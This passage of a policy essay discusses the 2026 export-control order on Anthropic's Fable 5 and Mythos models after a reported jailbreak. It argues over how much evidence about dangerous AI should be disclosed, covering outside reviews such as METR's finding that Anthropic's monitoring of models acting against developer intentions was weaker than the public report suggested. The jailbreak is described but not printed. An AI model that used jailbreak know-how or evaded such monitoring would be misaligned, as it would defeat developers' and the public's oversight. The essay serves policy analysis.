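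About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, though Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the paper. Their letter is good evidence that other models could also find and exploit flaws, but it adds no information about Amazon's test.

### The government's explanation

The Commerce Department did not publish its own assessment. Its fullest public defence of the decision seems to be Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," said Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the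 law didn't require it.

CAISI's opinion is public only at second hand. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had before the order and Anthropic's improved version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work justified the order, unless officials were worried about something other than the jailbreak.

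They may have been. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

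This worry fits Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does. Both may also have contributed, since the jailbreak could have alarmed officials who already distrusted Anthropic's choice of customers. If so, people outside the government spent much of June arguing about only part of the evidence.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was not a good reason to refuse. Kessler answered few of the questions in public testimony a month later.

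### Whether the order was retaliation

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before.

Anthropic sued, and EFF argued in a supporting brief that the Pentagon's sanctions violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for a public refusal. A court issued a preliminary injunction to stop the sanctions from taking effect while the case continued. EFF's retaliation claim concerns those sanctions, not the June order.

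There is some evidence that the June order was a punishment too. Kahn recounts an Axios report in which an unnamed source said Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris may have made matters worse, because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

But the original complaint came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to want it punished. The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month. Anthropic itself had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. One security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the government had simply believed the company's publicity.

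A real security worry and a grudge could both have played a part. Just Security suggested the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models were likely to face the same restrictions.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the order part of an ad hoc system of regulation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". He did not publish that evaluation either.

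In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

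Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Moussouris is right about the jailbreak, defenders are having more harmless requests blocked to stop something that was never much of a threat.

### Why biology is different

The June dispute offers weak support for secrecy. A company source told Reuters that programmers had already patched the flaws that worried the government, and Anthropic published a fairly detailed account within eighteen days.

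In biology, evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous to publish. Suppose testers get a model to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, and a virologist confirms that the method would work. The transcript is then the best evidence against the model, but nobody should publish it, even after the model is patched. Even the wording of the successful question could help an attacker who has the same model.

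Officials could still publish how many people took part in a test, what training they had, how many succeeded with and without the model, and whether other models performed as well. Researchers who run trials of biological uplift already publish figures like these. Officials who withhold even the success rates are keeping more secret than the danger requires.

Secrecy can protect other interests too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first is a good reason for secrecy. The second mainly protects the company, although publishing commercially sensitive information could also help competitors build dangerous models sooner.

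### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers who can see the secret evidence could make an official warning much more believable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that officials are worried about 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. They announce that they have secret evidence against 63 of the models, but only 9 of those are dangerous, so one warning in seven is correct. If reviewers rejected 45 of the 54 false warnings and none of the true ones, half of the remaining warnings would be correct.

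In one such review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. This danger differs from misuse but raises the same problem of trust. The researchers read the internal report, while the public got a redacted version.

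The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because its safeguards were good. The withheld material included examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have been too confident.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the public can't tell how many critical reviews it has blocked.

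The terms were better by November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, so the secrecy here was largely commercial.

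In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic can't have welcomed that conclusion, which is some evidence of METR's independence. Still, Anthropic invites its own reviewers and decides how much to show them.

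Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because if they announce only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from a friendly one. She accepts some redactions, but she is writing about loss of control over AI, not biological weapons. Reviewers would have to withhold much more evidence about a dangerous virus, so it would matter more who chose them.

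A government could appoint a standing panel like the 1996 one, with security clearances, staff who can run their own tests, and the right to publish a dissent. It would need to work faster than the 1996 panel, which took eighteen months, because the June order lasted eighteen days.

### Standards, courts and later disclosure

Reviewers need a standard to judge the evidence against. Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four questions:

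- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak in Amazon's paper would score very low on the first question. It would score fairly high on the last, because the crucial prompt was three ordinary words. A standard therefore also needs to specify how much weight each answer gets. The first question should probably count most, because it measures marginal risk.

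Companies shouldn't write this standard alone, because they would gain from a lenient one. Congress could set the main criteria by law and let the Commerce Department fill in the technical details in public. Anthropic has asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the order, its chief executive had called for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. AI Village, a hackers' group, also accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states may regulate AI, but points out that no model could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

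Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. He has a point about speed, because officials who learned of a truly dangerous jailbreak could not spend months collecting public comments. A law could let them issue an order at once that would lapse after a week or two unless they justified it to a judge.

Judges can read secret evidence in private, as Judge Warren did in the Progressive case. But they usually defer to officials on national security, and they may hear only one side if the company's lawyers can't see the evidence. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions under export law from the procedure people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued over the June order on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether it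 was lawful.

Officials might also be more careful if they knew their evidence would eventually become public. The law could require them to publish it after a fixed time, or explain to a panel with security clearances why they still couldn't. Publication would work well for evidence about hacking, because a flaw is usually safe to describe once most people have installed the patch. In biology, a method for making a virus more dangerous could stay dangerous for decades, so the public would have to rely mainly on the panel.
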